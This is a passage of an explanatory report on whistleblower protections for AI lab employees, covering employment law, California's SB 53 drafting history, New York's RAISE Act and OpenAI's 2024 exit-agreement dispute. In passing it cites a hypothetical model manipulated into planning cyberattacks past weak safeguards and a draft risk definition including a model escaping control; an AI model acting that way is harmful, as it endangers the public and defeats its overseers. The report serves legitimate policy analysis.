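# Whistleblower protections for AI lab employees in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

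## How whistleblower law works and what the two state laws are

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws on the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California enacted SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) in September 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in December 2025 and finalized its text in March 2026. Both laws require companies that develop these models to publish how they manage the gravest risks and to report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 also prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who warn of danger, but the RAISE Act has no such rule. Judging how much this difference matters requires some knowledge of ordinary American employment law.

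### Employment at will and its exceptions

Every US state except Montana presumes that employment is "at will". According to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), this means an employer can dismiss someone at any time, for any reason or none, unless the reason is illegal. The employer can also cut pay or benefits without notice. A contract can override the presumption, but companies typically negotiate individual contracts only with senior staff.

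A dismissed employee therefore has to show that the employer acted for a reason the law forbids. The US government's *Termination guidance for employers* lists discrimination by race, sex or age among these reasons, along with retaliation for reporting illegal or unsafe workplace practices. Whistleblower law prohibits this kind of retaliation. "Retaliation" means firing, demotion or other harm that an employer inflicts because of a report. A whistleblower remains an at-will employee whom the company may still dismiss for poor work, so lawsuits in this area are largely about the employer's motive.

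Some of the protection comes from court rulings, which give employees less certainty than statutes do. Courts in many states will not let an employer fire someone for a reason that violates public policy, and firing someone for reporting a crime often counts. According to NCSL, most of those states recognise only policies already stated in a constitution or statute, while a minority also consider professional codes or a broader idea of the public good. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, points out that even an employee with a lawyer often cannot predict how a court will apply the doctrine. That is a serious defect, because the employee has to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled.

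### Four questions to ask of any whistleblower law

Whistleblower statutes vary widely in whom they protect, what those people can report, who must receive the report, and what remedy an employee has if the employer retaliates. Lawyers call a report that meets a law's conditions a "protected disclosure".

Whistleblower laws usually cover current and former employees. Some also protect applicants, interns and volunteers, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises members of Congress on the subject. For AI companies, contractors are the important borderline case. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the companies frequently use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws). A law that covers only employees leaves those contractors out. But Bommasani,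 Singer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that covering outsiders costs more, since developers may have to build extra reporting channels for them.

Whether a report is protected can depend on who receives it as well as what it says. Some laws protect only reports to particular recipients, such as an inspector general, while others also protect public statements. Under the narrower laws, an employee who gives a document to a journalist instead of a regulator may lose all protection.

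Remedies typically include reinstatement, back pay and legal fees, but a good claim can still fail for procedural reasons. The House guide lists filing deadlines ranging from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act, the main statute for federal employees. It also describes an extreme case, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act, which prohibits retaliation but gives the whistleblower no way to seek relief.

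### Reports of lawbreaking and reports of danger

The remaining question, what an employee may report, causes the most difficulty in AI. Many statutes use what can be called a violation standard, which protects employees who have good grounds to believe that their employer broke a law or regulation. Others add a danger standard, which protects warnings that the employer's conduct seriously threatens the public, even if it is legal.

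The danger standard is well established. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees who reasonably believe they have evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Illinois law uses similar wording, but covers all employees in the state and requires only a good faith belief. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards* lists this kind of danger alongside violations of law, gross mismanagement and abuse of authority.

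In a heavily regulated industry, the choice between the two standards may matter little in practice, because a company that endangers the public will often be breaking some rule. Few such rules have applied to AI developers. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. Such a release may be plainly risky without violating any law.

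Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give a fuller example. A company trains a model that outperforms its competitors, and a routine safety evaluation shows that a user could, with a little manipulation, get the model to plan and carry out cyberattacks. The evaluators believe the attacks could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. Writing before either state had acted, Bullock and Arnold thought a creative prosecutor might win a case against the company after a disaster, but that it was at best highly uncertain whether the company had broken the law. An employee fired for confidentially reporting the results to a government agency might therefore have had no legal claim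 at the time.

Their explanation is that law tends to lag behind new technology, and their example is file sharing. When Napster started in 1999, it was unclear whether its service was legal. By the time the courts settled the question, other sites were using slightly different methods, which lower courts held to be lawful until the Supreme Court reversed them in 2005. Under a violation standard, an employee would have had to guess how the courts would rule.

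Employees also face risk under trade secret law. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reveals a trade secret to report a danger, without suspecting a violation, does not have that immunity and could be sued as well as fired.

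Most of the serious arguments for caution about a danger standard concern secrecy. LawAI's guide argues that if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could obtain a rival's technical secrets by hiring one employee who knew them. Publicity about a dangerous capability might also help others reproduce it. LawAI proposes protecting a broad class of warnings but restricting who may receive them, for instance to a government office that can handle sensitive material. This seems a reasonable trade-off, though the protection's usefulness would then depend on how well that office handles the warnings.

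A danger standard does not protect every sincere worry. Bullock and Arnold expect that a federal bill using the phrase "substantial and specific danger" would probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harm. AI safety staff often worry about what future systems might do, so this limit could exclude many of the warnings they would want to give.

### California's general statute before SB 53

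California already had a strong general whistleblower statute, which protects employees in every industry. LawAI's guide, written while SB 53 was still a bill, called it the most important existing protection for people at frontier AI companies, because most of them are headquartered in the state. The statute remains in force, and SB 53 adds to it.

*Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024) protects public and private employees, but not independent contractors. An employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation, so a report based on a reasonable mistake can still qualify. The protection applies even when reporting violations is part of the employee's job, as it may be for a safety tester. It also covers employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, and employees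 whose employer suspects they have reported something or are about to.

An employee may report outside the company, to a government agency or the police, or inside it, to a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Testimony to a public body holding an inquiry also counts. The section does not list the press as a permitted recipient.

An employer that retaliates owes the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, on top of other remedies, and a court can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. The rules on proof also help the employee. The California Supreme Court explained in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022) that the employee has to show that retaliation was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the dismissal or demotion. The employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard,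 that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons.

Section 1102.5 has three gaps that matter for AI. First, it protects only reports of suspected violations of law. LawAI's guide gives the example of a model that, with some coaxing, provides extremely effective help to a person trying to make a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway without breaking any law, the section does not protect a tester who alerts the government. Second, the section bars any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents protected reports, but does not mention contracts. LawAI thought that the same wording in an early draft of SB 53 would probably not cover a nondisclosure agreement between a company and one individual. Third, the section does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. An AI company may well regard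 most facts about an unreleased model as trade secrets, so the scope of this exception is open to dispute.

### The absence of a general federal law

Federal law does not fill these gaps. Congress has written whistleblower protections sector by sector, usually as part of a larger law on each industry. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces more than 20 of them, in fields including airlines, railroads, nuclear power, food safety, pipelines and securities. No single statute covers safety warnings by private-sector employees in general, and none is specific to technology workers. The House Ombuds guide suggests that technology workers may be able to use the Occupational Safety and Health Act or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate fraud law, where the facts fit.

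An AI employee's concern often will not fit federal whistleblower law. An engineer who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon is not reporting an unsafe workplace or a fraud on investors, and would have to recast the warning as one of those to get federal protection. In June 2025, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues wrote in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that AI employees had no dedicated protections and had to rely on patchy state laws. Bills to create a federal protection have followed, but Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* still described them as proposals in 2026.

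### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The states moved first. In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of academics and policy experts to advise on a different approach. Their final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, appeared on 17 June 2025. It took no position on any bill but named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make the industry more transparent.

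Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, on 7 January 2025 according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the state Senate gave final approval on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to 8. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

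The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most of the law concerns transparency. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Section 4 contains the employee protections, in a new chapter of the Labor Code. The chapter introduces a danger standard, limited to catastrophic risk and to employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents.

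New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes with the legislature, and signed the law making those changes on 27 March 2026. The final version, which the law firm Wiley summarises in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and closely follows its transparency rules, but is stricter in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

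California's SB 53 includes whistleblower protections specifically for AI workers. New York's RAISE Act does not, although an early version did. The Act also rules out private lawsuits, so an employee who suffers retaliation would have to rely on section 740 of New York's Labor Law, a general whistleblower statute. Unlike California's general whistleblower statute, section 740 already covers contractors and uses a danger standard.

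## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

The demand for whistleblower protections specific to AI workers grew out of a dispute over contracts at OpenAI. On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the company had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

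OpenAI's exit documents included a nondisclosure agreement and a non-disparagement agreement. Nondisclosure agreements, which many technology companies use, forbid revealing confidential information. Non-disparagement agreements forbid criticizing the company, even if the criticism uses only public facts. The non-disparagement agreement caused the scandal, but the nondisclosure agreement turned out to be harder to remove.

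### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI staff often expected most of their pay to come as equity, a stake in the company that they received in stages. Once a portion had "vested", they regarded it as theirs.

Departing OpenAI employees received a separation letter that gave them 60 days to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue the company) if they wanted to keep any vested equity. But Vox, which obtained hundreds of pages of documents for a second report on 22 May, reviewed two cases in which the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to study them, and a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

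Besides a promise not to sue, the release limited what departing employees could say about OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces its main clauses. The employee agreed not to disparage OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" and to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence was a breach. Anyone who broke these promises was liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur. Since the clause set no upper limit, the LessWrong post warned that one critical blog post could in principle cost a former employee more than everything they owned.

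The secrecy clause made the ban on criticism more effective. Former employees who kept quiet could not explain why, so outsiders could easily take their silence to mean they had no serious complaints.

Companies usually offer departing employees something extra, typically severance, for signing an exit agreement. OpenAI instead let them keep equity that had already vested. It claimed the authority to take this equity away under the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed it. Chief executive Sam Altman signed those documents on 10 April 2023. They said that former employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. They also let the company reduce the equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, and gave it complete discretion over who could sell.

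OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their shares on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a "tender offer", an occasional sale that the company arranged and could exclude them from. When one former employee declined to sign the exit agreement and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be ineligible for future tender offers unless he signed. If he still refused, he would have no way to sell shares that might be worth millions, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

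A court might well have refused to enforce much of this. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Beth Barnes signed the release and later led research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that, according to legal advice she had since received, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. She also said it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity, so the threat did not affect everyone equally. But a person with seven days to decide and no lawyer could hardly count on winning such a case, and Vox found that most of those who hesitated gave in.

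The number of people affected is uncertain. The LessWrong post estimated from an admittedly incomplete list that more than 500 former employees might have signed. Non-disparagement terms went back to at least 2017, while the threat to equity seems to have applied only to people who left in 2019 or later.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and worked on forecasting AI progress. He came to believe there was a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human can) by 2027, and a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. In 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety", according to a New York Times story carried by NZ Herald. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024.

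Kokotajlo then received the standard exit papers. He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, and in a LessWrong thread started by simeon_c he estimated that it made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He understood from the papers and his exchanges with the company that he would lose the equity in 60 days if he did not sign. After discussing it with his wife, he told OpenAI that he could not sign because he considered the policy unethical. The company accepted his decision.

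Kokotajlo had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined OpenAI, and it still bound him after he left. By refusing the exit papers, he kept only the right to criticise the company without revealing its secrets. He wrote in the same thread that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future but was not yet sure what he would want to say. He was therefore weighing a known sum of money against a freedom he might never use, and it is easy to see why others signed.

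He did not lose the money in the end, because OpenAI backed down once the story was public. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who represented him without charge, later wrote that restoring the equity had helped draw attention away from the company's mistake.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, also refused to sign. According to his account, summarised by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign espionage, and shared it with OpenAI's board after a major security incident. Human resources gave him a formal warning for sharing it. The company later dismissed him, citing a leak of information, and he said he was told that the memo was why he was dismissed rather than warned. OpenAI offered him his unvested equity, worth close to $1 million, in return for his signature. This is only Aschenbrenner's side, although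 thezvi noted that OpenAI had not responded to it after more than a week. If the account is accurate, abolishing non-disparagement agreements would not have helped him, because his trouble began when he reported a concern internally while he still worked there.

### What OpenAI withdrew and what remained

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her this was a change of policy. On 18 May Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation". He apologised, saying he had not known about it and the company had never used it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

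Vox's second report made these explanations harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents. The signatures show that the company had formally authorized the threat, but they don't prove that either man knew about it, because executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause.

The company then went further, promising to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual provision also stops the company from criticising the employee. On 23 May it told former staff in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units" (quoted in NBC Los Angeles, 2024). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement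 Clauses* (2024), the release covered a majority of past employees.

Former employees disagreed about how complete the release was. Some received emails saying that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Barnes pointed out that the original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, which left the legal status of an informal email unclear. Another former employee, Jeremy Schlatter, found that he was free to criticise OpenAI but apparently still could not reveal that the agreement had existed. The company gave him permission to mention it when he asked.

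To get around the secrecy clause, the LessWrong post proposed that people who were not bound by an agreement say so publicly, which would make the silence of others more telling. The post counted only five people who had publicly reported their release and suggested that many others had not received one. Piper disagreed. She had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that they were free, as did many others. She had heard from no one who had not been released, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get an email but could obtain a release by asking. Piper's evidence seems stronger than the count of public statements, since most people have little reason to announce that a contract no longer binds them.

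OpenAI still had other ways to put pressure on former employees. It told Vox that former employees had been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change, but it did not commit to keeping it that way. CNBC reported that in at least two tender offers former employees could sell at most $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. The company also kept a contractual right to buy back a former employee's stake at "fair market value" whenever it chose.

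The release also did not lift ordinary confidentiality agreements. Barnes thought these, rather than the non-disparagement clauses, were among the biggest obstacles to criticizing AI companies on safety, because they cover anything an employee observes at work. After the release, an evaluator who had seen a worrying test result in May 2024 could therefore call OpenAI reckless but could not describe the test. Barnes also listed informal pressures, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate with a critic or making life harder for the critic's colleagues.

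### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees tried to address this larger problem by publishing *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter asking AI companies to accept four principles. TIME counted thirteen signatories, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees. Five former OpenAI employees signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Four current OpenAI employees and two other former ones signed anonymously. The remaining signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

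The Right to Warn letter argued that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are. The signatories said the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. They argued that until governments oversaw the companies effectively, employees would be among the few people able to hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements prevented employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

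The signatories argued that existing whistleblower protections were inadequate because they deal mainly with lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. This is a familiar weakness of protections tied to legal violations. The signatories asked companies to fill the gap voluntarily.

The Right to Warn letter's first principle was that a company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over "risk-related concerns", and should not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. This would have ended OpenAI's exit terms and closed the loophole over tender offers, because it barred "hindering any vested economic benefit", not just cancelling it.

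The second principle called for a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An internal hotline would not have been enough, because the company would control what happened to a warning.

Under the third principle, companies would support "a culture of open criticism" in which employees could raise concerns with the public as well as the same three recipients, provided they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.

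In the letter's fourth principle, which went furthest, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed. They accepted that employees should not release such information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Public disclosure was thus meant to be a last resort, but until a company set up such a process, its employees should "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

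### Objections and replies

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections were needed in some form but called the letter a serious error. He objected mainly to the fourth principle. He argued that confidential information from a leading AI company could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and that the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose it on their own judgement. In his view, it would have been enough to ask for the freedom to discuss risk without confidential material.

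Achiam also feared that safety staff would lose influence inside the companies. He said company leaders had long tolerated and even supported public talk about AI catastrophe, on the sole condition that nobody leaked. He expected product teams to stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers reserved the right to denounce a launch afterwards. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that this did not have to happen. In her experience, colleagues had included her in launch discussions knowing that her concerns could delay or stop a release, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her example addresses only part of Achiam's worry, since objecting in a meeting does not involve publishing secrets.

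Saunders and Ziegler said the fourth principle was meant to get companies to create a reporting process that people would actually use. On this view, the threat of public disclosure gives companies an incentive to do so, and a company with a credible process has little to fear from it. Hilton used OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe risks, to show why employees needed somewhere to turn. He considered the policy thorough and well drafted, but said commercial pressure might leave the team applying it too little time to do the work properly. If the company broke its own commitment, an employee could complain only to the company.

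"Carte blanche" overstates the letter's request, which came with conditions. Achiam's criticism that the request was underdefined is stronger. The letter mentions risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction, and it does not specify who would decide whether a reporting process was adequate or had failed. In a dispute, the employee and the company would probably give opposite answers. thezvi, who supported the first three principles, thought the fourth would do more harm than good and doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible. He thought it highly reasonable to protect people from lawsuits and blacklisting, but thought an employee who leaked confidential information in an emergency might have to accept being fired.

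The letter also offers little evidence of wrongdoing and describes no specific unsafe decision at any company. Nanda said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at the time at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. He signed because he thought any company trying to build such powerful technology had to earn public trust, and because he wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. His position is reasonable, since a reporting channel has to exist before anyone needs it. The confidentiality agreements also limited what the other signatories could disclose, so outsiders could not tell how much there was to disclose.

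Kokotajlo made one specific allegation to the New York Times, that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India without approval from a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models. He said some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but two members of Congress later wrote that Microsoft had reversed its denial. The episode suggests that an employee's account could bring out facts that a company had disputed, although the test was almost two years old by the time he described it.

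OpenAI did not address the four principles in its public reply. Spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already offered employees an anonymous integrity hotline. The hotline fell short of the second principle because reports went to the company itself.

### The securities complaint and the letters from Congress

ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. An accompanying letter to the agency's chair, dated 1 July 2024 and written on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, called for swift and aggressive enforcement.

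The complaint relied on an SEC rule that forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke federal law in four ways. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. The agreements required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They barred employees from disclosing agreements that themselves contained violations. They also made employees waive the financial rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers.

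This was a clever but narrow use of existing law. The whistleblowers could challenge the contracts for potentially obstructing reports of securities violations, but not for potentially obstructing warnings about a dangerous model.

OpenAI pointed to the changes it had made in May and said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. On 22 July five U.S. senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked Altman to confirm that the company would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked whether it would remove other terms that could penalise critics, such as exclusion from tender offers (U.S. Senate, 2024). Kwon replied on 31 July, and NDTV (2024) reports that he assured the senators OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones. On tender offers, he repeated only that the company would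 not cancel vested equity, which did not answer the senators' question.

Chuck Grassley (2024), a Republican senator with a long record of work on whistleblowing, wrote to OpenAI the next day, citing the Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint. He asked for copies of the revised agreements, how many times since 2023 employees had sought OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. His staff had requested records twice in July. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a reprinted Washington Post story, noted that OpenAI had not yet provided the documents. Altman responded publicly that the company wanted employees to feel comfortable raising concerns and had voided the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity.

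On 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent a more searching letter (Warren and Trahan 2024). They asked how many reports the integrity hotline had received since its introduction in March, how many had reached the board, and whether anyone had suffered for making one. The employee handbook now promised freedom to report to the government, and they also asked which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employment or severance agreement.

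### From companies to legislators

The Right to Warn letter made no request of legislators. Its principles were promises for companies to adopt, and Lessig likewise urged OpenAI and its competitors to adopt them. But the signatories had identified a gap in whistleblower law that only a legislature or the courts could close, which made it difficult to stop at company promises. A company's promise protects only its own staff, and the company may later change its policy or dispute what it promised.

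On the day the letter appeared, Kokotajlo and his group told the New York Times that self-regulation would not be enough and called on lawmakers to regulate the industry. Kokotajlo described a democratically accountable system of oversight rather than a whistleblower statute, but the two are connected. As Lessig pointed out, employees could safely report only illegal conduct. Lawmakers can therefore widen the protection either by making more dangerous conduct illegal, which automatically protects reports of it, or by adopting a danger standard.

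The SEC whistleblowers asked a government agency to act under existing rules. Grassley's letter also sought to ensure that OpenAI's contracts did not interfere with disclosures the law already protected. Warren and Trahan went further. They doubted that employees had enough protection to warn about the "potentially unique risks posed by AI tools", and said they were seeking information to decide whether Congress needed to intervene. Federal bills came later, but California's legislature was already considering SB 1047, which had a section protecting AI employees.

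## How the provisions passed in California, and why

The California Legislature passed whistleblower protections for AI employees twice. Governor Newsom vetoed the first set along with the rest of SB 1047 in September 2024, and signed a narrower set in SB 53 a year later. SB 53 began as little more than a whistleblower bill. Senator Wiener turned it into a transparency bill in July 2025, and amendments in early September removed its protections for contractors a week before the final votes. The successive texts show what changed, but it is much less clear why the protections survived, because hardly anyone who took part has given a reason.

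| Version | Who had protection | What they could report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Breaches of the bill and risks of serious harm |
| SB 53, February and March 2025 | Employees and corporate officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks | "Critical risk", and false or misleading statements about managing it |
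| SB 53, July 2025 | Employees and contractors; outside risk-assessment firms and their staff, against gag terms | Catastrophic risk, and breaches of the bill's transparency rules |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and breaches of the transparency rules |

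### From SB 1047 to a whistleblower bill

SB 1047 would have allowed employees to report a developer's noncompliance to the state's Labor Commissioner or Attorney General, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for an 11 September hearing. San Francisco Public Press' investigation *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* describes a wider section that would have protected almost everyone who worked on AI development and also covered warnings of serious harm that had not yet happened.

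The employee section was a small part of SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model and to be able to shut the whole system down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and created a state board to oversee the industry. In his veto message, which the committee quotes at length, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Neither objection concerned employees. He also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener could therefore propose the employee section again without having to answer any criticism of it from the governor.

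SB 53 started as a placeholder stating that the legislature intended to pass safeguards for frontier models. On 27 February 2025 Wiener replaced that text with whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster for academics and startups. Both measures had also been in SB 1047. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) described the result as a "slimmed down version" of the vetoed bill.

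SB 53 contained a danger standard from the start. The February draft applied to developers that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing power. It defined "critical risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would cause more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, a model committing what would be a crime if a person did it, with little human involvement, or a model escaping control. An employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed such a risk, or that the developer had made false or misleading statements about managing it. The employee could tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate.

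Parts of this draft look hasty. It uses the terms "covered models" and "critical harm" without defining them. "Covered model" was SB 1047's term, so Wiener's office had probably carried the passage over from that bill. The draft also defines a contractor oddly, as a firm and its responsible managing officer, together with any supervisors, managers and officers whom the Labor Commissioner has found personally responsible for a wilful violation. That wording would suit a rule about whom to punish. Read literally, it does not clearly cover a freelance tester, the kind of contractor most in need of protection. Even at its broadest, then, SB 53 may have protected contractors less securely than its supporters assumed.

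The rest of the section was drafted more carefully. Developers would have to tell employees about their rights and give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting critical risks. Anyone who used the channel would receive monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors would see the reports every quarter, except for reports that accused them. In court, the rules on proof would follow those of section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute. An employee could also ask for a temporary order against the employer, and the judge would have to consider how the retaliation might frighten other employees into silence. The California Legislature's marked-up text shows that the amendments of 27 March changed none of these provisions.

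The bill passed two Senate committees 13–0 and the full Senate 37–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the hearing on 8 April, records no opposition letters. The committee's staff called whistleblowers "an essential safety valve" in an industry that outsiders lacked the expertise to evaluate.

### The July expansion

Three weeks after the governor's working group published its final report, Wiener added the transparency rules that now make up most of SB 53. His press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said the bill "retains its protections of whistleblowers" and covers both employees and contractors. The expansion also strengthened those protections in several ways.

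Employees could now report breaches of the bill's own transparency rules as well as dangers. This partly solved the problem that so little of what AI companies did was illegal. A developer would have to publish and implement a safety protocol, so an employee who saw the company ignore its protocol could report a violation.

The July text also addressed contracts, which neither the earlier drafts nor section 1102.5 had mentioned. It forbade contracts that stopped employees from reporting. It also barred developers from using contracts to prevent reports that section 1102.5 already protected, which fixed a weakness in the general statute, but only for AI developers.

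A new clause covered outside organisations that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk, along with their staff. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis for a hearing on 16 July, developers could not use contracts or policies to stop them from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. As the committee summarises it, the clause dealt only with such restrictions on reporting, so a developer could still have dropped an evaluation firm that had made a report.

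"Catastrophic risk" replaced "critical risk", and the model now had only to "materially contribute" to the harm. The casualty threshold remained at 100 until the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told Wiener that a hundred "seems like a lot", as San Francisco Public Press reported. The committee's amendments lowered it to 50. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, later said of the threshold, "We had to pick a number." The choice affected employees because a warning about a smaller disaster would not count as a warning of catastrophic risk.

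The committee also wanted the Attorney General to publish an annual summary of employees' reports, without identifying the employees or the companies, and wanted the reports to be exempt from public records requests. The employee provisions were at their strongest by this stage. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) records that the Assembly's judiciary committee had backed the bill 12–0 and the privacy committee 10–0.

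### The removal of contractors

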